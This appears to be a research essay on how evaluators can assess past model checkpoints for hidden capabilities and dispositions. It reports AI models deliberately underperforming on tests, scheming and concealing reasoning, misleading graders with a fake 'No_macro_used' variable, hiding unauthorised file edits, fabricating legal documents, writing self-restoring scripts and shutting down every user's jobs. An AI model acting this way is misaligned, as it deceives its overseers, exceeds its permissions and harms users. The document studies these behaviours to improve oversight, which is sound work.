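The models in the auditing game and in Jang and colleagues' training experiments were all artificial cases. They show that deliberate underperformance is possible and which methods can reveal it, but not how often it arises on its own.

Tice and colleagues report one of the clearer cases without such training. They told Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, to do its best on grade-school mathematics. While looking through files for the test, it found a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it scored too well. It then solved 20 of 30 problems, and in some of its reasoning it explained that it was giving a wrong answer to stay under the threshold. In a control condition, it read instead that it would not be deployed if it scored poorly.

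Two of the noised versions solved all 30 problems. If a version had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, it would get a perfect score by luck about five times in a million, so trying several hundred versions doesn't explain the two perfect scores. The perfect runs also contained no comments about deployment. This is good evidence that Mistral Large had been deliberately underperforming, though researchers had designed the situation to reward it for doing so.

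Jang and colleagues similarly tested leading commercial models, telling them that they were in reinforcement learning and that showing a high level of dangerous ability would lead to shutdown or retraining. When given little further information, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave deliberately wrong answers to avoid spreading harmful knowledge. They rarely reasoned about protecting themselves from training. When the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a way to underperform, accuracy fell by as much as 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

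In another version, 12 models had to find the information in files. A judging model classified 23.3% of the runs as exploration hacking when the files contained all of it, and 17.9% when they contained the least of it. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously, since many reasoned about the training but took no action. The 17.9% figure is slightly at odds with that conclusion. It also isn't a rate for real training, because the researchers wrote the files and measured only what the models did when they believed they were being trained.

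The evidence here does not show a commercial model underperforming on a real pre-release test to avoid restrictions, or a company training a model to do so. An evaluator should treat both as possible, but neither is the obvious explanation for a low score.

### Whether an earlier checkpoint gives a cleaner reading

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. Jang and colleagues say that exploration hacking requires a model to be aware of its training, be inclined to think strategically, and be able to form a plan, carry it out and keep it up even as training discourages it. A checkpoint that can't tell it is being trained or tested can't underperform in response. In the running example, checkpoint A, the base model, is therefore less likely than C to underperform deliberately, and comparing the two could be informative.

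However, an earlier checkpoint isn't necessarily less aware, so evaluators would have to measure how awareness changes over the training run. Even a checkpoint that lacks awareness could underperform by reflex if the developer trained it to. A less aware checkpoint is also often worse at following instructions, so poor elicitation may account for more of its low score. Evaluators could end up replacing a small risk of sandbagging with a large risk of under-elicitation.

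Earlier checkpoints have a different advantage if a developer did train the model to underperform. Jang and colleagues saved versions of their programming model after 40 and 180 steps of this training. Reinforcement learning raised the suppressed score of the 40-step version to two or three times its starting level, but the 180-step version was resistant. An evaluator who suspects C should ask for a checkpoint from soon after the suspicious behavior began and one from before it, which would be even more useful for comparison. The blue team was not allowed to work out which original models the red team had started from, because comparing scores would have made the blue team's task easier.

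### What the fall from B to C shows

With checkpoint B available, the evaluators have that comparison. B completed 35% of the hazardous tasks and C only 4%. How far this should raise suspicion depends on how often such a fall happens for innocent reasons. Suppose the evaluators begin with a 5% probability that C is sandbagging. They expect a fall of this size 90% of the time if it is, and 30% of the time if it isn't. The updated probability is

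0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14.

The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. If a fall in performance has many common causes, it should only moderately increase suspicion of an uncommon one.

Refusals, filters, lost skills or a lucky choice of snapshot could explain C's score, and the auditing game revealed other innocent causes. When the red team gave Baobab and Maple their harmless habits, it unintentionally lowered both models' scores on the hacking test by around 10 points. The organisers had to leave those results out of the game because they couldn't prove that the skill was gone. Two other models often ran out of time at tic-tac-toe, and their results varied with the computer that ran them. Jang and colleagues' programming model got worse at school mathematics, probably because its training examples had changed its style of reasoning.

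To narrow down the causes, the evaluators would first retest B and C together on new tasks, with the same tools, time limits and computers, and count refusals separately. They would then fine-tune both on the same few correct demonstrations from the test, using the controls described earlier for telling elicitation from teaching. Suppose B rises from 35% to 42%. If C rises from 4% to 40%, it almost certainly kept most of the skill, since the same demonstrations added only 7 points to B's score. If C reaches only 7%, later training probably removed the skill, although concealment that resists this fine-tuning remains possible.

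A recovery to 40% would not show why C had scored 4%, because the same few demonstrations could overcome a refusal habit, unfamiliarity with the answer format or sandbagging. To tell these causes apart, the evaluators would need an untouched copy of C. They could test whether its score depends on the stated consequences of doing well, read its reasoning and see whether adding noise improves its answers. If these checks found nothing, the developer might still have trained C to underperform by reflex, and the developer's training records would be the best place to look for evidence of that.

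Someone who only wants to know what B could do needs much less evidence, because B scored 35% regardless of how C did. But B may also have been deliberately underperforming, so the evaluators should give it the same demonstrations before settling on a figure.

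## What a checkpoint was disposed to do

Even a reliable figure for what checkpoint B could do leaves open what it tended to do while the company's staff were using it. Capability, as defined earlier, is a checkpoint's best performance within a budget. A disposition is an average over situations:

Disp(θ, a, D) = the average, over situations s drawn from D, of the probability that θ does a in s.

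θ again stands for the checkpoint's weights, a is an action such as getting around a restriction, and D is the mix of situations the checkpoint meets. To measure a disposition, evaluators therefore have to match D as well as keep the weights unchanged. A single violation shows only that the checkpoint had a nonzero probability of committing it in that situation.

Capability and disposition can also move in opposite directions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, assess an early snapshot. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed far more readily than any other model it had studied. But the snapshot was worse than two older Claude models at sabotaging other AI models, and Apollo thought it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

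### Situations, test awareness and rare events

A model can behave well when it starts a task from the beginning but badly when something has already gone wrong. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) describe tests by the AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview didn't sabotage research tasks spontaneously. When the institute started it partway through a sabotage attempt, however, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, and mostly did so covertly. Establishing how a past checkpoint behaved therefore requires finding out which situations it met, and how often.

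Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to look for signs that Mythos Preview was treating conversations as tests. It found them in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, though the model usually didn't write that it was being tested. The signs appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns in those tests, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) in ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic.

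Anthropic then damped these internal signals in an early version of the model. Misbehavior rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with harmful requests, but remained below the rate of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the early version's original test results had somewhat understated its misbehavior. Researchers can also study real use, as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does with 8,600 transcripts of coding sessions, but they can do this for a past checkpoint only if someone kept the logs.

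The worst behavior can be extremely rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 sessions has a 1% chance of containing at least one case. By the rule for zero successes given earlier, evaluators would need about 3 million sessions with no cover-up to show that the rate is below one in a million.

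This helps explain why Anthropic's 24-hour review of an early version missed the worst behavior, which appeared only in later use. Anthropic also says that its automated auditor, a model that plays the user, does not simulate very long sessions well, and that limiting access to a few testers reduced the variety of tasks.

Evaluators can learn more about a rare action by replaying the situation that led to it. Anthropic cut real transcripts just before a destructive action and had the model continue from there many times. This measures how likely the action is in a situation known to be risky. To get the overall rate, evaluators would also need to know how often such situations arise.

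In a similar experiment, Anthropic had the base model and the final model continue the same unfinished transcripts. The final model cheated on tasks and took unrequested steps more often than the base model, but concealment and destruction were modestly less common. This suggests that post-training strengthened some of these dispositions and weakened others. But the transcripts came from post-trained models, so their earlier steps may have led the base model into misbehavior it would not have started on its own.

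### Early versions of Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview

Apollo Research advised against deploying the early Opus 4 snapshot "either internally or externally" because of how often it schemed and deceived where deception was useful. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* includes a transcript in which the snapshot writes a small self-restoring script and fabricates legal documents. One transcript can't show how common this was, but Apollo's overall findings matched Anthropic's own observations.

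Anthropic attributes the results largely, though not entirely, to the snapshot's more mundane tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a session. Most of Apollo's tests had system prompts telling the snapshot to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt for a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic later made several changes, including restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. Based on similar tests of its own, it believes the final model behaves roughly like other released models in such scenarios. Its explanation is plausible, but it has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, which would have tested the explanation most directly.

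Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions. One early version saw the answer to an estimation task in a database search that was accidentally too broad. It submitted that answer and widened its margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Another found a way to edit files without permission, then kept the edits out of the change history. A third shut down every user's evaluation jobs after a researcher asked it to stop one.

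Anthropic is fairly confident that these were attempts to finish assigned tasks by unacceptable means, with no hidden goal behind them. Even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, but they were more dangerous because they were more capable and staff gave them more freedom. Anthropic describes the final model as greatly improved but doesn't claim that the tendencies are gone.

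A count of incidents should be reported with a count of sessions. If a final version accounts for a tenth of all use and behaves exactly like its predecessors, it will produce only about a tenth of the incidents.

### Meinke's case for looking before the end

People eventually noticed the early versions' misbehavior, but Alex Meinke is concerned with a model that learns to hide it. In Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), he argues for examining the whole training run. He explains his reasons more fully in an appendix to the version that Apollo Research posted on the forum LessWrong.

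He defines scheming as a model covertly pursuing goals its developers don't want while concealing its intentions or abilities. He restricts the term to fairly stable goals that could lead to a loss of human control. A schemer escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and evaluators can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations.

Meinke claims that if scheming arises, evaluators could detect it at some point during post-training, and that continued training would then make it much harder to detect. If both claims hold, testing the final checkpoint isn't enough. He is very uncertain, but puts the chance that both are true at somewhat more than 50%. Both claims are about what happens if a model schemes, so this isn't his estimate of how likely scheming is. He also thinks a merely plausible case would justify the extra checks,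 which is reasonable if their burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent.

### Would scheming show during training?

Meinke considers reinforcement learning on long tasks the most likely source. Such training teaches a model to plan towards goals, and it may pick up an unwanted one. On some tasks, pursuing that goal openly would earn a lower reward. When the model plays along for the time being, it earns a higher reward, and training reinforces the pretence. Because the model has to work out this new strategy, Meinke expects traces of it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

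Models from OpenAI and Anthropic already write about how graders will score them, and Meinke reports that this appears to increase over training. Apollo also found in a July 2026 paper that companies' own reinforcement learning makes models seek reward more. Thinking about the grader is milder than scheming, but it shows that reasoning about training can appear in a model's text.

In a second scenario, post-training happens to select a deceptive character from the many that the base model can imitate. This character wouldn't need to reason its way to deception, but Meinke expects it to misbehave openly many times before it learns what its overseers can see. His main evidence is a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat for reward also attempted sabotage, pretended to accept their training and reasoned about harmful goals. Anthropic's *Alignment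 Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company's experiments produced misaligned models, but that small changes to its normal training process didn't readily make a model coherently or subtly misaligned.

Meinke thinks scheming is unlikely to arise in pretraining, which gives a model much less reason to pursue goals. If it did arise there, he sees no reason to expect checks during training to detect it.

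The best objection to this part of his argument is that a model may never write the revealing thought down, and the evidence for this also comes from Mythos Preview. In one training task, Mythos Preview used macros, which the instructions forbade, and then defined an unused variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but Anthropic's translation of its internal activity described a trick to mislead one. Meinke's expectation also depends on developers not training the written reasoning itself. Anthropic discovered that a technical error had given its reward code access to the written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes.

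This weakens Meinke's claim but doesn't refute it. His claim requires only that the scheming surface some of the time, and the false variable was visible in the code even though the reasoning wasn't visible in the text. A greater difficulty is that detectable behavior can still go undetected. Anthropic had seen similar cheating while monitoring training, including attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, but couldn't tell how this would carry over to real use.

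Early checkpoints can also produce false alarms. The earliest snapshots of Opus 4 were often incoherent and claimed goals that ranged from spreading internet memes to ending civilization. One sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included published transcripts about such an AI. An evaluator who saw only one of these role-played conversations might report that the checkpoint was scheming when it was imitating a text. Repeating the test in varied situations would help distinguish the two, since scheming in Meinke's sense is stable and this role-play wasn't.

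### Would further training hide it?

Continued training changes a model's behavior first. A broadly deceptive model gets a lower reward in most situations where it deceives, so training favors a version that deceives only where it hasn't been caught. A model that misbehaves when it thinks no one is watching will sometimes be wrong and get penalized, and each penalty makes it more cautious. By the end of training, evaluators who want to see the misbehavior would have to convince a capable, careful model that nobody is watching.

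One could reply that penalties usually do what developers intend. The same training that would make a schemer cautious would teach an ordinary cheating model to be honest, so the final model's good behavior could have either explanation. Meinke's account shows only that good behavior is weak evidence against a model being a competent schemer, and it isn't evidence that the model is one.

Meinke is less confident in his claim that the written reasoning would become less revealing. He gives three causes, one of which is internalization. Reinforcement learning often penalizes long answers, so a model that has used a strategy thousands of times benefits from no longer spelling it out. On Apollo's tests of covert action, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote about being tested less often than GPT-5.5 had. Meinke suggests that the newer model recognizes these tests so easily that it doesn't need to write about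 being tested, though it might instead suspect tests less often.

Anthropic gives a reason to think internalization has limits. If Mythos Preview's written reasoning doesn't discuss a topic, any thinking about it has to fit within the computation that produces a single token. The model does much better on complex tasks when it can reason at length, so a complicated plot would probably leave traces in its written reasoning. But Anthropic acknowledges that holding back on safety research may not require much reasoning.

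Another cause is training a model to sound helpful and harmless, which may soften the wording of its reasoning even when the developer deliberately scores only the final answers. Meinke argues that the effect can spread from answers to reasoning. The error with the reward code shows that developers can also score the reasoning by accident. Anthropic doesn't know whether that error affected how Mythos Preview reasons.

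The remaining cause is developers' repeated corrections. A team that finds alarming reasoning can train on a new dataset of more innocent reasoning, test again, and repeat until the alarming text is gone. Each correction may be sensible, but Meinke argues that after enough rounds the process is hard to distinguish from training directly against the evidence. A developer can answer that it looks for the causes of the alarming reasoning and fixes them. If so, what each round changed matters more than the number of rounds, but only the developer's records can show whether it did this.

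Meinke acknowledges that the final checkpoint might be enough if researchers learn to detect scheming reliably from a model's internal activity. The methods that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview can raise suspicions but are some way from detecting scheming reliably.

### Why the deployed model isn't all that matters

A simpler objection to studying intermediate checkpoints is that only the deployed model can hurt anyone. On this view, the public has no reason to care that a checkpoint used slurs in March if the released model never does.

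Meinke accepts this for slurs, because evaluators can easily test the released model for them. He thinks it fails for properties that are hard to check in the final model but possible to check during training. His main example is scheming. Another is a secret loyalty, where someone trains a model to covertly serve one client when it sees a particular cue. Testers of the final model would have to guess the cue, but the training data would probably contain it.

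The objection also assumes that companies deploy only their final checkpoints. Anthropic's staff were using early versions of Mythos Preview when most of the incidents occurred, and some outside pilot users had access too, so the early versions were the deployed models during those weeks. Checkpoint B in the running example was also a deployed model, whatever C turned out to be like.

### How Anthropic tries to avoid hiding a problem

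The *Alignment Risk Update* discusses what Anthropic calls Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. A model trained on an alignment test may learn to pass that test without behaving better anywhere else. Anthropic notes that the same can happen without direct training, if a team keeps adjusting a model until its test results improve.

Anthropic's main safeguard is to keep three things separate: the audits and monitoring that find a problem, the simple test that the team then builds to recreate it, and the training data for the remedy. The team tries out remedies against the simple test. Anthropic doesn't train against the original audits and monitors, so they can still provide a fairly independent check afterwards.

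After the early incidents, Anthropic added training tasks that tempted Mythos Preview to escalate its permissions, delete things or exceed its instructions, and penalized it for doing so. Some tasks began after a violation had happened and trained the model to admit it. None rewarded the model for completing the task, since that could have taught it to break the rules more discreetly. Anthropic also didn't recreate the office settings in which the incidents had occurred, so better behavior in those settings would suggest that the training had generalized. Anthropic concludes that the risk of Goodharting was low.

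The design is good, but it can't remove the pressure that Meinke describes, because Anthropic still acts on what its audits find. Suppose a developer has ten possible remedies, all of which merely hide the problem, and each has a 20% chance of passing an independent audit. If the developer tries them in turn until one passes, the chance of ending with a clean audit is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Outsiders who see only the last audit can't tell this from a remedy that worked the first time, so they need to know how many remedies the developer tried.

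Other criticism concerns whether Anthropic follows its own rules. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* covers three incidents in which training exposed Claude models' reasoning to oversight. With Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority. The post argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing such an error, and that similar mistakes with riskier models could be fatal. The error found during the work on Mythos Preview had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supports the complaint. It makes the company's assurances about how it trained these models less reliable, though it doesn't show that any of them hides its reasoning.

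### Did training fix the tendency or hide it?

Suppose that B got around restrictions in 5% of test sessions, and that after the developer trained against this, C did so in none. The training may have removed the tendency, or it may have only suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. METR recommends considering the second possibility when assessing loss-of-control risks. To tell which explanation is right for C, evaluators need observations that should differ between the two.

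| What the evaluators try with C | If training fixed the tendency | If training hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Situations like those in the corrective training | No violations | No violations |
| Situations unlike that training | Few or none | Violations return in some |
| Real sessions, replayed from a risky moment | Few or none | More than in obvious tests |
| Damping the internal signs of test awareness | Little change | More violations |
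| Starting C partway through a violation | C stops and reports it | C often continues |

The top row can't help, because both explanations predict the same result. Unfortunately, it also describes the easiest test to run.

The evaluators should run every test on both B and C. If a test doesn't detect the behavior in B, a clean result for C is no evidence that C lacks it. Anthropic's original audit gave little idea of how serious the early Mythos Preview's behavior was, so passing that audit couldn't have shown that the final version was free of it. The company has since added more targeted tests. For Opus 4, Anthropic had tests that detected the early snapshot's behavior but no results from those tests for the final model.

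If C still broke restrictions in 5% of risky moments, the chance of seeing no violations in 100 independently replayed sessions would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the rate had fallen to one in 1,000, the chance would be about 90%. A hundred replays without a violation would therefore be strong evidence against the 5% rate, but would not rule out a rarer or more selective tendency to break restrictions.

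Bad results also need careful interpretation. Mythos Preview continued sabotage more often than earlier models, but this may partly reflect a greater readiness to follow the direction of any transcript it receives. Damping test awareness can change other behavior, so Anthropic also damped unrelated signals for comparison.

The pattern of change between B and C provides further evidence. If the developer saved checkpoints just before and just after the correction, evaluators can see which violations stopped. If violations fell only in situations that resemble the new training data, that suggests the model learned a narrow lesson. If they fell equally in situations very different from that data, a real change of disposition is more likely.

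Investigators also need to know why B broke restrictions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to trace such behavior to the conditions of training and to ask whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic did a little of this with Mythos Preview. It searched the training data for phrases and commands from the misbehavior and sometimes found examples that had reinforced closely related actions. If B's violations came from one faulty grader, and the developer repaired it and retrained from an earlier checkpoint, the tendency is probably gone. If the developer left the grader alone and added examples of good conduct, C may have learned in which situations good conduct is rewarded.

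None of these tests would catch C if it broke restrictions only in response to a cue that nobody thought to try. Testing the checkpoints between B and C would then be more useful than testing C further, because one of them might still respond to the cue openly or mention it in its reasoning.

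## Evidence about a checkpoint that is no longer in use

Evaluators can test B, or the checkpoints between B and C, only if the developer kept the weights. By the time anyone asks what B could do, the developer's staff have usually moved on to a newer model. If B's weights are still archived, the evaluators need to confirm that the file is B and then test it fairly. If the developer deleted the weights, the evaluators have to infer what B could do from other evidence.

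### Is this the right file?

If investigators ask for the checkpoint that the company's staff used in March, the company could supply a weaker one from a nearby point in training, by mistake or on purpose. The investigators would then run every later test on the wrong model.

A cryptographic hash (a string that identifies a file) prevents part of this, because in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. If the company publicly registered a hash in March that it said was B's, evaluators can hash the file they receive and compare the two. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since March, but not that it was ever B, because the company could have registered the hash of a weaker checkpoint or any other file.

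The company could also delete the weights and keep quoting the hash. A proof of retention guards against this. The company registers a fingerprint that covers every block of the file, and from time to time a checker picks random blocks and asks for an answer that the company can compute only from those blocks. If 1% of the blocks are missing, 300 random challenges have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Passing the challenges shows that the company still holds the registered file, but not what the file contains.

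An auditor has to connect the saved file to the model that people used. While the checkpoint was in use, an auditor could have checked which file the company's servers were loading and certified its hash. A later auditor can compare the file with logged conversations, since the right file should usually give the logged responses a higher probability than a neighbouring checkpoint does. Even an average difference in log probability of 0.01 per token would add up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, making the responses about 22,000 times as likely under the right file. This comparison works only if the logs are genuine and include the sampling settings, and it can only identify the best match among the files the auditor has.

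Companies often compress a model's weights before putting it into service, which changes the hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) handles this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can sign statements about what it has run. The environment compresses the model and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. It can also run a safety test and sign a statement linking the result to the test and the model's hash. Years later, evaluators could be confident that an old score belonged to checkpoint B, though they would still have to judge whether the test was good.

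A matching hash also doesn't show how B was produced. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes between showing that nobody has altered the stored data, which requires a hash, and showing that the developer performed the training honestly, which requires re-running it. The difference matters when inferring A's abilities from B's, because the inference depends on the training between them. Re-running everything would take as much compute as the original training, so verifiers check samples. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer registers a hash covering each epoch's checkpoints, a random draw selects some short segments, and a verifier re-runs them to check that they end near the registered weights. The trainer deletes the checkpoints that weren't selected. A training run can therefore pass this check and leave almost no old checkpoints to test.

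In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose a signed chain that contains a fingerprint of the weights at every training step, so that a verifier can match a checkpoint to its place in the run. With the chain, training a model with about 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Their practical version assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify the software that signs the chain. Even a perfect chain wouldn't show which checkpoint the company gave to its staff in March.

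### Old weights and new tests

Once the evaluators have the right file, they also need the old tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. On its old set of 170 tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported 320 minutes for the same model, after METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and changed its testing software.

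METR also ran the old tasks on the new software and got an estimate of 270 minutes. So the software change by itself didn't raise the estimate, and the increase came from the new tasks and from chance. All three estimates are well within one another's confidence intervals. The interval for the 320-minute estimate, for example, is 170 to 729 minutes.

The estimates for other models changed much more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the new one, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was therefore about 16 times as long as the older model's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. If an evaluator had only an old-suite score for B and a new-suite score for C, the change of suite could easily hide or exaggerate the difference between B and C.

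The remedy is to run both checkpoints on the same suite, but METR could do this for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer public, and others, such as GPT-3, needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR ran two models on the new tasks with the old software before their developer withdrew them.

A developer that archives a checkpoint should also archive the prompts, tools, task files, grading code and sampling settings used to test it. The programming interface can also change. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 returns an error if a user sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. An evaluator couldn't use that version to repeat an old pass@k test at its original temperature.

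Raw results are also worth keeping because they let people recalculate old estimates. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and a statistical model turns the passes and failures into a time horizon. The time horizon can therefore change when METR changes its statistics, even if nobody runs the AI model again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old series of estimates beside the new one. It also links to the raw data and analysis code, so anyone can recalculate an old estimate even after the AI model is no longer available.

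### Records from the time

If B's weights are gone, records from the time are the best substitute. The next best evidence is tests of neighbouring checkpoints, then how quickly a later model relearns a skill, and finally traces of past training inside a later model. Mathematically recovering the lost weights would be better than most of these, but it works only in unusual circumstances.

A log showing that B completed an attack still sets a lower bound on B's ability. A logged failure is less useful than it would be if B still existed, because nobody can rerun B with a better prompt. Evaluators can at least reread the transcript to see whether B refused, ran out of time or gave the right answer in a format the grader rejected.

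Training records can even allow the developer to rebuild B. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines a training transcript as a run's settings, data sequence and intermediate snapshots, and notes that the settings and data determine the resulting weights almost exactly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) notes that developers routinely save checkpoints during large runs. A developer that lost B may therefore still have a checkpoint from 50 steps earlier, and could rebuild B by restoring that checkpoint and repeating the 50 steps.

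Rebuilding checkpoint B requires the exact order of the data and the optimizer's state, meaning the running averages that the training algorithm uses to size its updates. For reinforcement learning, it also requires the attempts the model made and the scores they received, since a new run would sample different attempts. Small differences in computer arithmetic would probably give the rebuilt file a different hash from B's, so the evaluators would have to judge whether its weights and behavior were close enough to B's.

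### Estimating B from A and C

Suppose the developer still has A and C, but has neither B nor any record of its scores. A scores 2% and C scores 4%, and B came halfway between them in a post-training run of 1,000 steps. Linear interpolation gives an estimate of 3% for B. Assuming only that the skill never declined gives a range of 2% to 4%. B actually scored 35%, so both estimates are far too low, and the developer cannot detect the error from the scores of A and C.

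To rule out a peak, evaluators need a limit on how fast the score can change. If it can move by at most L percentage points per step, then the highest possible score between two checkpoints that are D steps apart and score s₁ and s₂ is

(s₁ + s₂ + L × D) / 2.

If the score can change by at most 0.1 points per step, it could have peaked as high as (2 + 4 + 100) / 2, or 53%, between A and C. If the developer had kept a checkpoint every 100 steps and each one scored 4% or less, the peak could be at most 9%. Closely spaced checkpoints are therefore far more informative than two distant ones, but the conclusion holds only if the score never changed faster than the limit. The score on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles rose abruptly, and deliberately removing a skill can make a score fall just as abruptly. Evaluators should check the training records for a new dataset or reward between the checkpoints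 before they assume that nothing sudden happened.

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a skill that rose and fell. The researchers trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another. At the switch, their German models were getting 13.8% of words wrong. After 4,000 training updates on French, a model's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had dropped to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% it would have reached with scrambled audio. Someone who tested only the untrained model and the final one would have no reason to suspect that a checkpoint in between could transcribe German.

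A nearby later checkpoint can support a firmer conclusion without any assumption about steady change. If a checkpoint from 20 steps after B scores 36%, and those 20 steps of training fit within the elicitation budget, then B had the capability under the budget-based definition. A good score from a checkpoint 20 steps before B wouldn't establish this, because the training in between might have damaged the skill.

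### How quickly a later model relearns

People often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. If models do the same, evaluators could fine-tune C on the hazardous skill and treat unusually fast progress as a sign that an ancestor once had it.

Plantinga and colleagues found that models relearned a lost first language 14% faster than models that had never been exposed to it. The advantage remained when the comparison models had first learned a related language, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model without the early exposure. But 14% is a small difference that nobody would notice without a carefully matched comparison.

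Models that never had a skill can also learn it quickly. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without rewarding them for predicting replies to check. When the researchers then began rewarding these predictions, the most advanced models reached the required level with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the preparatory steps that restored the optimizer's state. The rest of their chess training had taught them much of what they needed. Fast learning by C is therefore weak evidence that B had the skill.

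Marosi and Antal also compared these models, which had never had the skill, with others that had learned it and then lost it. Starting from the same level, the models that had never had it needed 5 to 20 times as much data. The ratio was 4 to 11 for writing chemical formulas as text. For subject–verb agreement in web text, it was 0.8 to 2.7, so having had the skill before sometimes made no difference. Their removal methods had also removed less of this skill than of the others.

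In one test that could be especially useful to an auditor, the researchers resumed ordinary chess training, still without any replies to check. Models that had unlearned the skill through gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the relevant examples, recovered most of it within 12 steps, while models that had never had it hardly changed. Because the resumed training contained no replies to check, the models can't have relearned the skill from examples of it.

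Evaluators would struggle to find the right comparison for C. Checkpoint A predates B, but Marosi and Antal found that as models improve in general, they need less data to learn a withheld skill, so C might learn faster than A just because it is a better model. The choice of examples also affects how well a model relearns. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned some information recovered nearly all of it after about 24 training steps on texts with the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones. Texts that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect.

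Slow relearning doesn't show that the earlier model lacked the skill either. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes training a new, randomly initialized model to imitate one that had unlearned a skill. The unlearned model relearned the skill quickly, but its imitator took substantially longer, although both were derived from a model that had it. If C was trained by this kind of imitation, its slow progress would reveal little about what the company's model could do in March. Even a clear result would show only that some ancestor of C had the skill, and wouldn't establish the date or the 35% figure.

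### Recovering the weights from fine-tuned versions

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) that the exact weights a model had before fine-tuning can sometimes be recovered. They used several models that other people had fine-tuned from the same source with LoRA, a method that makes only a restricted, "low-rank" change to each grid of weights. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-16 change to it can be described with about 131,000. Each fine-tuned model's weights are the shared source weights plus its own low-rank change, so with enough models an algorithm can separate the two.

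The algorithm uses the average of the versions as its first estimate of the source. For each version, it finds the low-rank change that best turns the estimate into that version, then subtracts that change from the version. It averages the results to get a better estimate, and repeats. For Mistral-7B, an open language model, this took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop computers and undid the model's alignment training.

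The evaluators need the full weights of several versions, all made from the same source model through low-rank changes. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no widely released family of models that met these conditions. In the running example, the method could recover B only if the company had made several LoRA versions of B and kept them. It couldn't recover B or A from C alone, because endless combinations of starting weights and changes produce C.

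### Traces inside a later model

Yang, Yan and colleagues (October 2026) tested in *DANGERLENS* whether two models that refuse equally well can still differ internally because of their earlier training. They made pairs of models from the open Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests and then received the same safety training. Both refused nearly everything in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

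The researchers then translated the models' internal activity into words, listing the 20 most likely words at many points inside each model as it answered 800 harmful prompts. A separate language model, which was not told which model each word came from, judged whether the word named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. In one example, the model refused a request about deception while "phishing" appeared on its list.

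The models with a harmful past had more of these words on average at all three sizes. The gap was largest in the 4-billion-parameter models, at 0.106 words per list. When the researchers trained both groups of models on the same new harmful examples, those with a harmful past began complying sooner. Identical refusals therefore don't show that two models have had the same training or that their safety is equally durable.

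This is much weaker evidence about a single lost checkpoint. Yang and colleagues detected the difference by comparing each model with a matching model that had not been trained on the harmful examples, and nobody has such a match for C. The size of the difference also depends on the translation method. With a simpler method, it fell by more than half in the two larger models and vanished in the smallest. Because the harmful examples taught the models to comply, the traces reflect an earlier willingness to help at least as much as an earlier skill.

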